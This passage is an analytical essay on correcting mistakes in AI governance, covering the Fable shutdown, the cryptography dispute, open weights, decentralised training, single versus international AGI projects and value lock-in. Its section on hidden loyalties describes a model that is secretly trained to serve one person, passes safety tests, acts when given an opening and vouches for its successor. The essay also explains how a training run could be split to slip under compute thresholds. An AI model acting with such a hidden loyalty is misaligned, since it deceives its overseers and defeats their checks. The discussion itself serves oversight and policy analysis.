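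The government also restricted the body best placed to help correct errors. In the week after the executive order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models for the government, but it could no longer use its findings to correct officials or companies in public.

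Outsiders can count how often officials wrongly delay or approve models only if the government publishes the dates of each review and a brief reason for each delay. It could publish these some months late. Suppose officials review 20 models in a year and delay five. Researchers could test those five once they were released. If four could do nothing dangerous that older models couldn't already do, the threshold for delay was probably too low. If a model that officials had approved in two days later helped someone break into a bank, the threshold was too high or the tests were poor.

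An agreed scale for rating jailbreaks would also help. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how much effort it requires and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first measure, and an outsider could have used that score to argue that the response was disproportionate. But the scale would be used to judge the same companies that are writing it, so someone else would need to test whether low scores were deserved.

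Secrecy also prevents the public from telling whether a government acted by mistake or out of a grudge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department's silence led people to speculate that the government was singling out Anthropic because of their earlier quarrel. The order may have been made in good faith, but officials gave the public no way to check.

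Courts and Congress can demand information that outsiders cannot, but they are slow. Kessler testified after Fable was back. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects them to use hearings and subpoenas to investigate the testing unit's work and independence. A president whose party held the majority would face less of this scrutiny.

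### The cryptography dispute

In December the government faced a danger that a recall could not remove. OpenAI and Anthropic had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret, and had told the government about them. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

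The companies replied on 5 December with *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announces no pause. They say that they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help people develop new attacks. They also say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Two days earlier, the White House had said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but both sides would want to avoid a panic, and nobody else has the details.

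The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, argues for disclosing cryptographic weaknesses carefully and against slowing the research that finds them, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a foreign agency finds the same weakness next year, a pause will have given it a head start on anyone trying to build a replacement.

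An episode from the 1970s supports her, with a qualification. While designing an encryption standard for the US government, IBM researchers found a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They made their design resistant to it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered it independently and published it around 1990. The secret did get out, but only after about 15 years, and the standard was safe from the attack throughout. Meanwhile, other designers, unaware of the method, produced ciphers that it could break.

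A secret would probably not last 15 years now, because open-weight models are only months behind and other people may soon have tools that can make the same discoveries. A short delay in publication can still help if engineers use it to prepare repairs. Stopping the research is harder to justify, because the weaknesses exist whether or not anybody looks for them, and replacing the cryptography in millions of devices will take far more people than one small team. The NSA also has mixed motives, since a weakness that endangers American banks may help it read foreign messages. Outsiders cannot tell which motive was behind its request.

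### The Covid-19 tests of February 2020

In early February 2020, the United States had only one authorised test for Covid-19. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had designed it and started sending kits to public health laboratories in the first week of the month. Before using a kit on patients, each laboratory ran it on samples that contained no virus. Within days many reported a positive signal anyway, and on 12 February the CDC publicly acknowledged the problem. Its investigation later found that synthetic viral material had contaminated one component, and that two ingredients of another could bind to each other and produce a signal without any virus.

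The faulty batch of CDC tests need not have mattered much, because university and hospital laboratories knew how to make such tests. Certified laboratories could generally use tests they had developed themselves, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The emergency procedure is meant to get new products into use faster, but here it stopped laboratories from using tests they could otherwise have used. On 20 February, only three of more than 100 public health laboratories had the CDC's test working, according to their association.

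Researchers running an influenza study in Seattle lost patience and tested their samples for the coronavirus without permission. They found it in a teenager who had not travelled, a sign that it was already spreading locally, and officials soon told them to stop. The laboratories' association asked the FDA for more freedom on 24 February. Two days later officials let laboratories leave out the most troublesome component of the CDC's test, and on 29 February the FDA allowed certified laboratories to start using their own tests before it reviewed them.

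The correction took about three weeks from the first complaints, roughly as long as Fable's return took. But a delay that long does much more harm in an epidemic. If infections double every four days, they grow 32-fold in 20 days.

The laboratories noticed the fault almost at once and told the right people, but the CDC could not quickly repair its test, and the FDA's rules prevented others from replacing it. South Korea also had a strong central health authority, but it authorised a private company's test on 4 February and others soon afterwards, so it did not depend on a single design. The American mistake was to rely on one supplier while a rule kept out the alternatives.

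The FDA's rules did have a purpose. In March 2020 it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. Many of the tests proved unreliable, and in May it tightened the rules again. A regulator can therefore be too strict and then too lax within three months. The FDA noticed that it had been too lax partly because scientists could buy the tests and check them.

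### Who corrects the corrector

These few cases cannot show how often governments get such decisions wrong. They became well known because something went wrong, and governments also make corrections that nobody writes about. The review of AI models may also have improved since June, when the framework did not yet exist. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review in September, and Altman called the process productive.

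It took one day to shut Fable down and 19 days to bring it back, which suggests that officials stop things faster than they allow them again. One reason is that the public will blame an official more for letting a dangerous model through than for delaying a useful one. If an order lapsed after, say, five days unless officials published their evidence, they would face some pressure to justify the delay. They would also have to compare the model with weaker ones before the deadline.

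The laboratories could show that the CDC's test was faulty because they had the kits. Anthropic could challenge the evidence against Fable because it had the model, Amazon's report and several rivals' models for comparison. In the cryptography dispute, only the two companies that made the discoveries can check the government's judgement, and they are the companies it wants to restrain.

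## Which mistakes could become permanent?

Fable's users got it back after 19 days, and American laboratories got permission to use their own coronavirus tests after about three weeks. Those delays did harm, but people could still reverse the decisions behind them. Sah's countries with ruined credit also had later years to recover. Other mistakes might leave nothing to restore, or nobody able to restore it. Even a small yearly risk of such a mistake adds up. If an arrangement has a 1 per cent chance each year of an error that people can repair, they can expect to repair about one a century. If the error is permanent, the same yearly risk gives them about a 40 per cent chance of being stuck with it within 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

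Under decentralised development, any one of many organisations may release something that nobody can take back. The risk with centralised development is that the only organisation able to act may make a mistake and then silence everyone who could challenge it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it had kept the weights private, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The developer can release a corrected version, but that protects people only from users who switch to it. Someone who wants the old model's instructions for making a nerve agent will keep the old copy and can remove any safeguards it has.

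Even when a model's weights are public, most people cannot run it on a large scale. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, point out that this takes specialised chips, which are mostly in big data centres and cost more than most people can afford. A government could therefore order data centres to stop running a dangerous open-weight model. That might stop a fraudster who needs 100,000 copies to telephone pensioners, but it would do little to stop someone who needs one copy for a week to plan a single attack.

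The danger from an old copy of a model can also shrink. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous in the weeks after its release, and less so once defenders have used similar models to find and fix the same flaws.

### Training without one big site

Many proposals for overseeing AI assume that frontier training happens in a few very large data centres, which inspectors can find by their electricity use and switch off if necessary. Chips that train a model together normally have to exchange updates constantly over very fast connections, so it makes sense to put them in one place. Newer methods let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. According to Kryś and colleagues, this can reduce communication by a factor of up to 500, which makes it possible to train over ordinary internet connections.

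Distributed training, in which one company coordinates several sites, is different from decentralised training, in which many people or firms pool their computers without a central coordinator. Companies already use distributed training. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a run that draws 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first. A regulator could still order the company to stop such a run. No participant could stop a fully decentralised run, because the other computers would reorganise and carry on. No network had achieved this by mid-2025, but some developers were aiming for it, both for training models and for running them afterwards.

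Both methods could help a developer evade rules based on how much computing a model takes to train. The European Union's AI Act, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. A developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations into four jobs of 3 × 10²⁴ and give them to four cloud companies, each of which would see only a job below the threshold. The companies might detect this by comparing records, but the jobs need not communicate often enough to attract attention. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that the activity at each site may look just like ordinary computing.

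Within a few years, a model trained over the internet might be covered by the law but have no developer whom a regulator could order to withdraw it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing of the largest frontier models. Their computing was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, because small projects would struggle to gather enough chips. But a network as powerful as Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days. That is twice the European threshold and roughly what developers used for GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

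### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one only by luck.

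An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In his main example, anyone could instead make one from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not keep the secret for long, and no government could confiscate all the glass. Most people would never use such a bomb, but among billions, hundreds would, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

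The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

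- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way of making states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A black ball could do its damage in several ways, which call for different kinds of protection.

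| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Atomic bombs made from household materials | Close surveillance of everyone |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | An authority that can bind states |
| Many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | An authority that can bind states, which then enforce the rules at home |
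| People use a technology in good faith and miss a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution by whoever goes first, if others do not rush in afterwards |

To show what close surveillance could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. If the system cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. Persuading people to be less destructive would help much less. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from individuals by only 5 or 10 per cent, since with some technologies one such person would be enough.

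He also argues that waiting for the danger to appear may be a mistake. A blogger might explain how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. Governments might then have only days to respond, but a surveillance system would take years to build. Treaties are slow too. The superpowers achieved only limited disarmament in decades of living with the danger of nuclear war.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He does not say whether the surveillance would be worth its dangers, but it would certainly make errors. He imagines that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The prisoners would have trouble getting such a system corrected, because anyone who campaigned against it might look like a suspect.

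The argument also supports centralised AI development less than it might appear to. It is an argument for a power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, which a government could have while ten companies built AI. A single project can also draw a black ball itself. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Earlier, scientists on the wartime bomb project had to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly concluded that it would not.

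### A single chokepoint or many defences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that safety depends on keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They want governments to invest in resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. This includes setting up early warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and helping hospitals secure their computers.

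Restricting access, which they call nonproliferation, protects people only while the restriction holds. If someone leaks the weights of a closely guarded model, society may have prepared no other defence. Restriction also leaves more people dependent on the same few models, so a flaw in one exposes all its users, much as computer worms spread among the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If only a few companies can build frontier models, only their researchers have the access needed for some safety work.

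In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails. Inspectors can control bombs partly because enriched uranium is hard to make. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rivals can match the frontier within months. This is a little too strong, because training a frontier model still takes a vast number of advanced chips. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them without those chips.

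Their best evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automatic tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. The two authors admit such transitions were not painless. Early in the internet's history, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

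*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that some disasters would not allow time to adapt. Its most concrete example is an engineered pathogen. AI could help someone design one without acting on its own, and a single attack could be enough to cause such a disaster. Unlike a software flaw, which a company can patch after an attack, deaths from a pandemic cannot be undone. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can make these harder to get, for instance by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The reply grants that their conclusions about resilience may hold despite its criticisms.

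The remaining dispute is mostly about timing. Suppose a country needs two years to set up reliable screening, and restricting a dangerous model delays an open-weight equivalent by three months. If the country starts work when it learns of the model, it will be exposed for 21 months after the equivalent arrives. If it started 21 months earlier, screening will be ready in time. Restricting access therefore does most good where governments are already building other defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that short restrictions can give defenders time. They also concede that governments have invested too little in resilience. Building resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the president can restrict a company with a single order.

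Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in their 2025 essay that some measures that increase resilience, such as encouraging open-weight releases and having several competing regulators, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They therefore advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government that changed course on open-weight releases could only discourage future ones, because the models already published would remain available.

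### Should there be one Western project?

If dispersed developers can make irreversible mistakes, one possible remedy is to merge the developers into a single project. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar assess this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. In practice, a Western project would be an American one.

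A merger would end the race between American companies, but Davidson and Hadshar think the benefit might be smaller than it seems. Teams within the project could still race each other, and regulation could slow the companies without a merger. Competition also gives companies some reason to outdo one another on safety, for example by publishing safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the American companies pooled their chips, they might work faster and extend their lead. If the lead grew from seven months to twelve, the project could spend five more months on safety at the most dangerous stage and still be seven months ahead. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to slow the Americans by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy and a shortage of new ideas might also slow the American project.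 Even with a longer lead, leaders who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to explain a pause.

Stealing a model's weights can do permanent damage, just as deliberately releasing them can. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. However, it would be a more valuable target, and a very large project would have many employees and buildings that spies could use to get in. Instead of merging the companies, the government could impose strict security on several of them. Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

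Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have no Western competitor, so it would have less reason to sell its best AI, and the rest of society would fall further behind it. It would also work more closely with the government, so each would be less able to check the other. Designers could limit the project by law or require it to let other companies sell access to its models. But its leaders or the government could reverse such a policy, whereas a company with rivals has to sell good products to survive. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that would reliably limit the project once it became powerful.

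They conclude that one project would probably be worse overall, because concentrated power could lead to a coup and a permanent dictatorship. They stress how uncertain this is, and think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen. Their conclusion also depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's, below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent would care more about slowing the race, but would still have to show that a merger would slow it once China had responded.

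Events since then have given their case some support. The Fable order showed that the American government could stop one of several developers within hours without owning or merging any of them, though not that it could slow them all down together.

### Who would find a hidden loyalty?

A secret loyalty in a model is one mistake that a single project might never discover. Someone inside the project could train a model to serve one person's interests while appearing to serve everyone. The model might answer ordinary questions honestly, pass every safety test and act on its loyalty only when it had an opportunity, such as when the army started using it to relay orders. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this would be easier to hide in a single project, because fewer independent people would have the expertise to expose it.

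Suppose five groups outside the guilty team know how to look for such a loyalty, and each has a 20 per cent chance of finding it. If they search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). If four of the groups worked for rival companies that have since closed, the chance falls to 20 per cent, and the remaining group works for the same director as the people who planted the loyalty.

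Real rivals would probably do worse than this, since they can rarely inspect one another's training. With five projects, five sets of insiders could also plant a loyalty in a model. But a disloyal model at one of five companies would face four comparable models from different makers, which it wouldn't if there were only one project.

Rival models might also be better at checking each other for planted loyalties than at most other kinds of checking. They often make the same honest mistakes, but a loyalty that one director planted would not appear in a rival's model unless somebody planted it there too.

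A hidden loyalty in an AI model could become permanent because developers use current models to help build and test the next ones. A disloyal model might pass its loyalty to its successor and then report that the successor was safe. If an employee became suspicious years later, every AI able to examine the evidence might have inherited the loyalty.

### Moral views that nobody can challenge

An authority can also do permanent harm while trying to do good, if it is wrong about what is good. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers how this could happen. People often use "lock-in" to mean a state of affairs that can no longer change. MacAskill points out that this excludes rulers who could change their values but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of society becomes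 locked in when a wide range of possible long-run outcomes shrinks to a much narrower one.

In the past, death prevented most rulers from making their views permanent. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Her successor, Elizabeth I, reversed this policy and outlawed the Mass, though England remained intolerant. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove this limit. A ruler might live indefinitely or leave behind an AI that enforced his wishes.

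MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that AI in charge of the machines that do the work of police and soldiers. It would store copies of the AI in many places so that no accident or rebellion could destroy them all. It would periodically reload the original and ask whether later versions still interpreted the constitution correctly, much as Americans could ask James Madison what he had meant if he were still alive.

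If a world authority had been able to make its values permanent in 1700, it might have protected slavery for ever and considered this just. In reality, campaigners could change one country's laws while others kept theirs, and each change gave people elsewhere an example to point to. Under a single authority, they would have had to persuade the one government that had already decided against them. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on people having to defend their views in open debate, which a dictator never has to do. Bostrom, whose own argument might favour a world government, similarly warns that people with a harmful ideology could capture it and might never allow the experiments that would show a better way.

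The rulers would not need all this technology at the start. A government might at first be able to secure its hold on power for only ten years. If it uses those years to find a way to stay for another 20, and those 20 to secure 40 more, it may never have to leave. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A temporary emergency power over AI could therefore become permanent, even if the people who granted it intended to take it back.

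### Values that nobody chose

Values could become permanently fixed even if power is dispersed, and MacAskill describes several ways this could happen. Two countries could sign a treaty and have AI systems in both enforce it indefinitely. Parents and companies could design the preferences of new people or new AI systems, so that new generations no longer bring fresh views. If defence became much easier than attack, every group could hold its territory forever, including any group with terrible values.

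Competition can also select values that few people would choose. A company that shows restraint may lose its customers to one that does not, and unrestrained business then becomes normal. Robin Hanson discusses this evolutionary path to stable values in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. In an earlier book, MacAskill proposed guarding against it by creating enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson objects to giving anyone that power, and he doubts that one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. MacAskill thinks it could, since even a small lead might grow quickly once AI was improving itself. If he is right, a race among many developers could end with one of them in sole control.

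*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower danger. People could lose influence over the economy, culture and government by following ordinary incentives, even without a hostile AI or a sudden advance. For example, a bank might let AI approve its loans because rivals that do so have lower costs. A ministry might then use AI to regulate the banks because its officials can no longer follow the banks' decisions. Each step could be sensible, even if the people taking it would prefer that nobody did. These steps resemble the many slightly harmful acts in Bostrom's table, except that the harm is a loss of control.

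Acting would be the difficult one of the four steps of correction here. Millions of people might notice that their opinions no longer mattered and say so, but no single decision would have caused the problem, and no official could reverse it. A central authority could in principle impose a limit on all the banks at once. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

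*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash, a war or a chip shortage might halt it and give people time to reconsider. This is a fair criticism of any prediction that human influence must keep shrinking, but an interruption would help only if people could still do the work themselves. For example, a bank that dismissed its last loan officers ten years earlier could not go back to human judgement if its AI failed for a month.

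## Can a mixed arrangement do better than either extreme?

A central authority could stop every bank from handing its decisions to AI, but it could also make its mistakes permanent. Most practical proposals for AI therefore centralise some tasks and leave others to many organisations. Such mixtures could work well, since Sah and Stiglitz found that several independent organisations, each with layers of review, can accept more good proposals and fewer bad ones than a single reviewer.

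### Two organisations with two reviewers each

Suppose that two organisations each have two reviewers, and a proposal goes ahead if both reviewers in either organisation approve it. If each reviewer approves it with probability p, one organisation approves it with probability p², and both organisations reject it with probability (1 − p²)². The chance that it goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p²)²

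These are the results for the earlier example, in which each reviewer approved 90 per cent of the 900 safe AI models and 20 per cent of the 100 dangerous ones.

| | Safe models released (of 900) | Dangerous models released (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 810 | 20 |
| Hierarchy of two | 729 | 4 |
| Two organisations, two reviewers each | 868 | 8 |
| Three organisations, three reviewers each | 882 | 2 |
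| Two organisations, one reviewer each, then a shared gatekeeper | 802 | 7 |

Two organisations with two reviewers each do better than a single reviewer on both counts, but they need more reviews. If the second reviewer in each organisation sees only what the first has approved, and the second organisation sees only what the first has rejected, each model gets about 2.3 reviews on average. With three organisations of three reviewers each, the average is about 3.6.

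The reviewers also have to be fairly accurate and independent. The formula gives a result above p only if p is above about 0.62, so each reviewer must approve more than 62 per cent of the safe models and less than 62 per cent of the dangerous ones. If overcautious reviewers approved only half the safe models, the two organisations would release 44 per cent of them. If all four reviewers shared one judgement 60 per cent of the time, they would release 15 dangerous models, compared with eight if they always judged independently.

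The shared gatekeeper resembles the American arrangement since June. Compared with two separate organisations of two, it blocks 66 more safe models but less than one more dangerous one. Letting developers appeal to a second gatekeeper would raise safe releases to 882, but also dangerous ones to 13.

For the worst dangers, a strict hierarchy is still the best of the two-reviewer arrangements. It beats two organisations of two if the harm from one dangerous release is more than about 36 times the benefit of a safe one. A sensible system might therefore require everyone's approval for a model that could help start a pandemic, but let any careful organisation release a better translation model.

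### Ostrom and overlapping authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying polycentric governance, in which several authorities have overlapping responsibilities and none has final authority over everything.

One of her first cases was a groundwater basin on the Los Angeles coast. By the 1940s, cities and companies were pumping out so much water that the sea was seeping in. Anyone who cut back alone would only have left more for the others. Some users sued the rest, and most users eventually agreed to limits, which a court enforced. An official called a watermaster published how much each user pumped. A separate district charged for pumping and bought water to refill the basin, while the county injected fresh water along the shore to keep the sea out.

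Nobody ran the whole basin. Users could notice cheating from the watermaster's figures and go to court without asking the water district or the county. But the lawsuit took 16 years, from 1945 to the final judgment in 1961, and many generations of AI models would be developed in that time.

Ostrom also found that small American police forces generally patrolled neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but that it made sense for many forces to share a crime laboratory. By the same reasoning, one office might collect reports of AI incidents from every hospital, while many separate groups test the models.

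Several recent papers recommend polycentric governance for AI. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "many legitimate centers of oversight" in place of a single chokepoint. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) draws on the separation of powers and federalism to propose that people, the state, companies and advanced AI systems check one another. But an overlapping authority helps only if it does some of its own checking and can act on what it finds. Many regulators had authority over the Boeing 737 MAX, and most of them relied on the FAA's judgement.

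### A monopoly on training alone

One compromise came out of the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's paper on a single Western project. A single project would pre-train all frontier models, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of data. It would also test them for catastrophic dangers and do any further training those two jobs required, such as producing AI agents to help with its research. It could do nothing else. More than five companies would adapt the models for hospitals, banks or schools and compete to sell them.

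This would end the pre-training race among Western developers, but not the race with China. The project would also have less power than an ordinary monopoly, because it could not charge the public high prices or spend its profits on lobbying.

Customers would still notice errors in the products and could switch to another company. Errors in the underlying model would be harder to notice, because every product would inherit them and nobody would have an independently trained model for comparison. Complaints about the model would also have to go through the companies selling the products. A pharmacist could complain to the company that sold her hospital its chatbot, but that company could repair only its own version. To get the underlying model retrained, it would have to persuade a project that has no competitors and loses nothing when a customer leaves.

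If the project kept the weights and gave companies remote access, it could withdraw a faulty model everywhere at once. But this would cut off every hospital and bank using the model, so the project's managers might hesitate even when the danger was real.

The most likely failure is that the project would expand beyond its limits. It would be the first to use every new model and would have its own research agents from the start. Officials might ask it to find flaws in the power grid's software, then to do the same for the army, and each request would seem reasonable. After ten years, the ban on other activities might have so many exceptions that it prevented very little. According to the proposal, more work is needed to find out whether anyone could reliably hold the project to its limits.

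The boundary between stages of training is another weak point. If companies could add dangerous abilities after pre-training, they would have a reason to race at that stage instead. The project would then also need the power to inspect what companies did with its models.

### The Manhattan Project and a project with nine founders

People who want the state to build AI often invoke the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She finds them useful mainly as a warning against giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone,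 and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions.

The Manhattan Project had a much simpler job than an AI project would have. It had one customer and one product, and a test showed whether the product worked. An AI model has millions of users, and many of its faults appear only when they use it.

The Manhattan Project was also bad at passing objections upwards. It began out of fear of a German bomb, but continued after Germany's defeat. In July 1945, 70 of its scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before offering detailed terms of surrender. Szilard sent it through official channels, but it did not reach Truman before the bombs fell, so he could not consider the scientists' objection, whether or not it was right.

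In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), MacAskill proposes a project meant to avoid concentrating power in one country. He models it on Intelsat, which a group of countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AGI.

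The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that kept to the rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Members would vote in proportion to their shares, except companies, which would have no votes.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, publishing its weights or setting its basic values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders.

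MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for the founders' agreement, which could let the United States make every major decision by itself. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares would carry votes. If the two-thirds rule counted only those shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77, or 67.5 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed.

Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ calculations, 100 times the European Union's threshold. Inspectors would also check that the model could not automate much AI research. Countries that refused to stop frontier training would lose all AI-related trade with members, while those that complied would get a share of the profits and access to some of the models.

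The founders would have different interests and therefore good reason to check one another's work. South Korean experts, for example, would look hard for a model's hidden loyalty to Washington. Such a loyalty would therefore be easier to detect under this design than in a national project. News of a problem would also reach several governments, each with a seat on the board if it had invested enough.

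MacAskill includes two precautions in case the United States tries to take over. The founders would split the encrypted weights between them, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders cooperated. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches for the data centres. If any founder could use the switches alone, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so by mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown that year would be 37 per cent. That is probably tolerable, because the others could turn the data centres back on.

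Changing the project's course would be much harder than stopping it. The United States could block any major decision, because the other members could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it. The other founders could also hold up a decision that the Americans wanted. If the current model had a dangerous fault and the replacement needed approval, six governments would have to agree on the replacement. Until they did, either the faulty model would stay in use or hospitals would have to go without one. Slow decisions are therefore the most likely failure, and MacAskill counts bureaucracy among his main worries.

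He would also have the project train models perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone else would have built. This would speed up AI, but he accepts that to gain a lead big enough to let the project stop and start. This is risky for error correction because a bigger jump in model size can introduce more new faults at once.

The treaty would be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent arrangement within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with an interim agreement, and the American share of votes fell from about 61 per cent at the start to under half in the 1970s. But satellites did not give the United States the means to ignore its partners. A country that came to dominate AI during those five years might see no reason to renegotiate.

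### Amodei's common limits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would keep the competing developers and put all of them under the same limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles that he wants Congress to turn into law:

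- Frontier developers would assess the risks each time they began to train a new model or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors work inside banks.
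- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
- A qualified agency would set thresholds of capability, and no developer could pass one without matching improvements in safety.

These limits would apply much earlier than most existing rules. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues criticise regulators for concentrating on AI that is already in use, when its designers' choices are hard to undo. Evaluators inside Google or Anthropic might have caught those companies' accidental training on their models' written reasoning. They could report such problems to a regulator, which could order every developer to slow down. Developers would then no longer fear losing customers to a rival that carried on.

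The waiting period would also help undo errors, because it would give testers two or three months to find a hidden loyalty before the model could pass it on to its successor.

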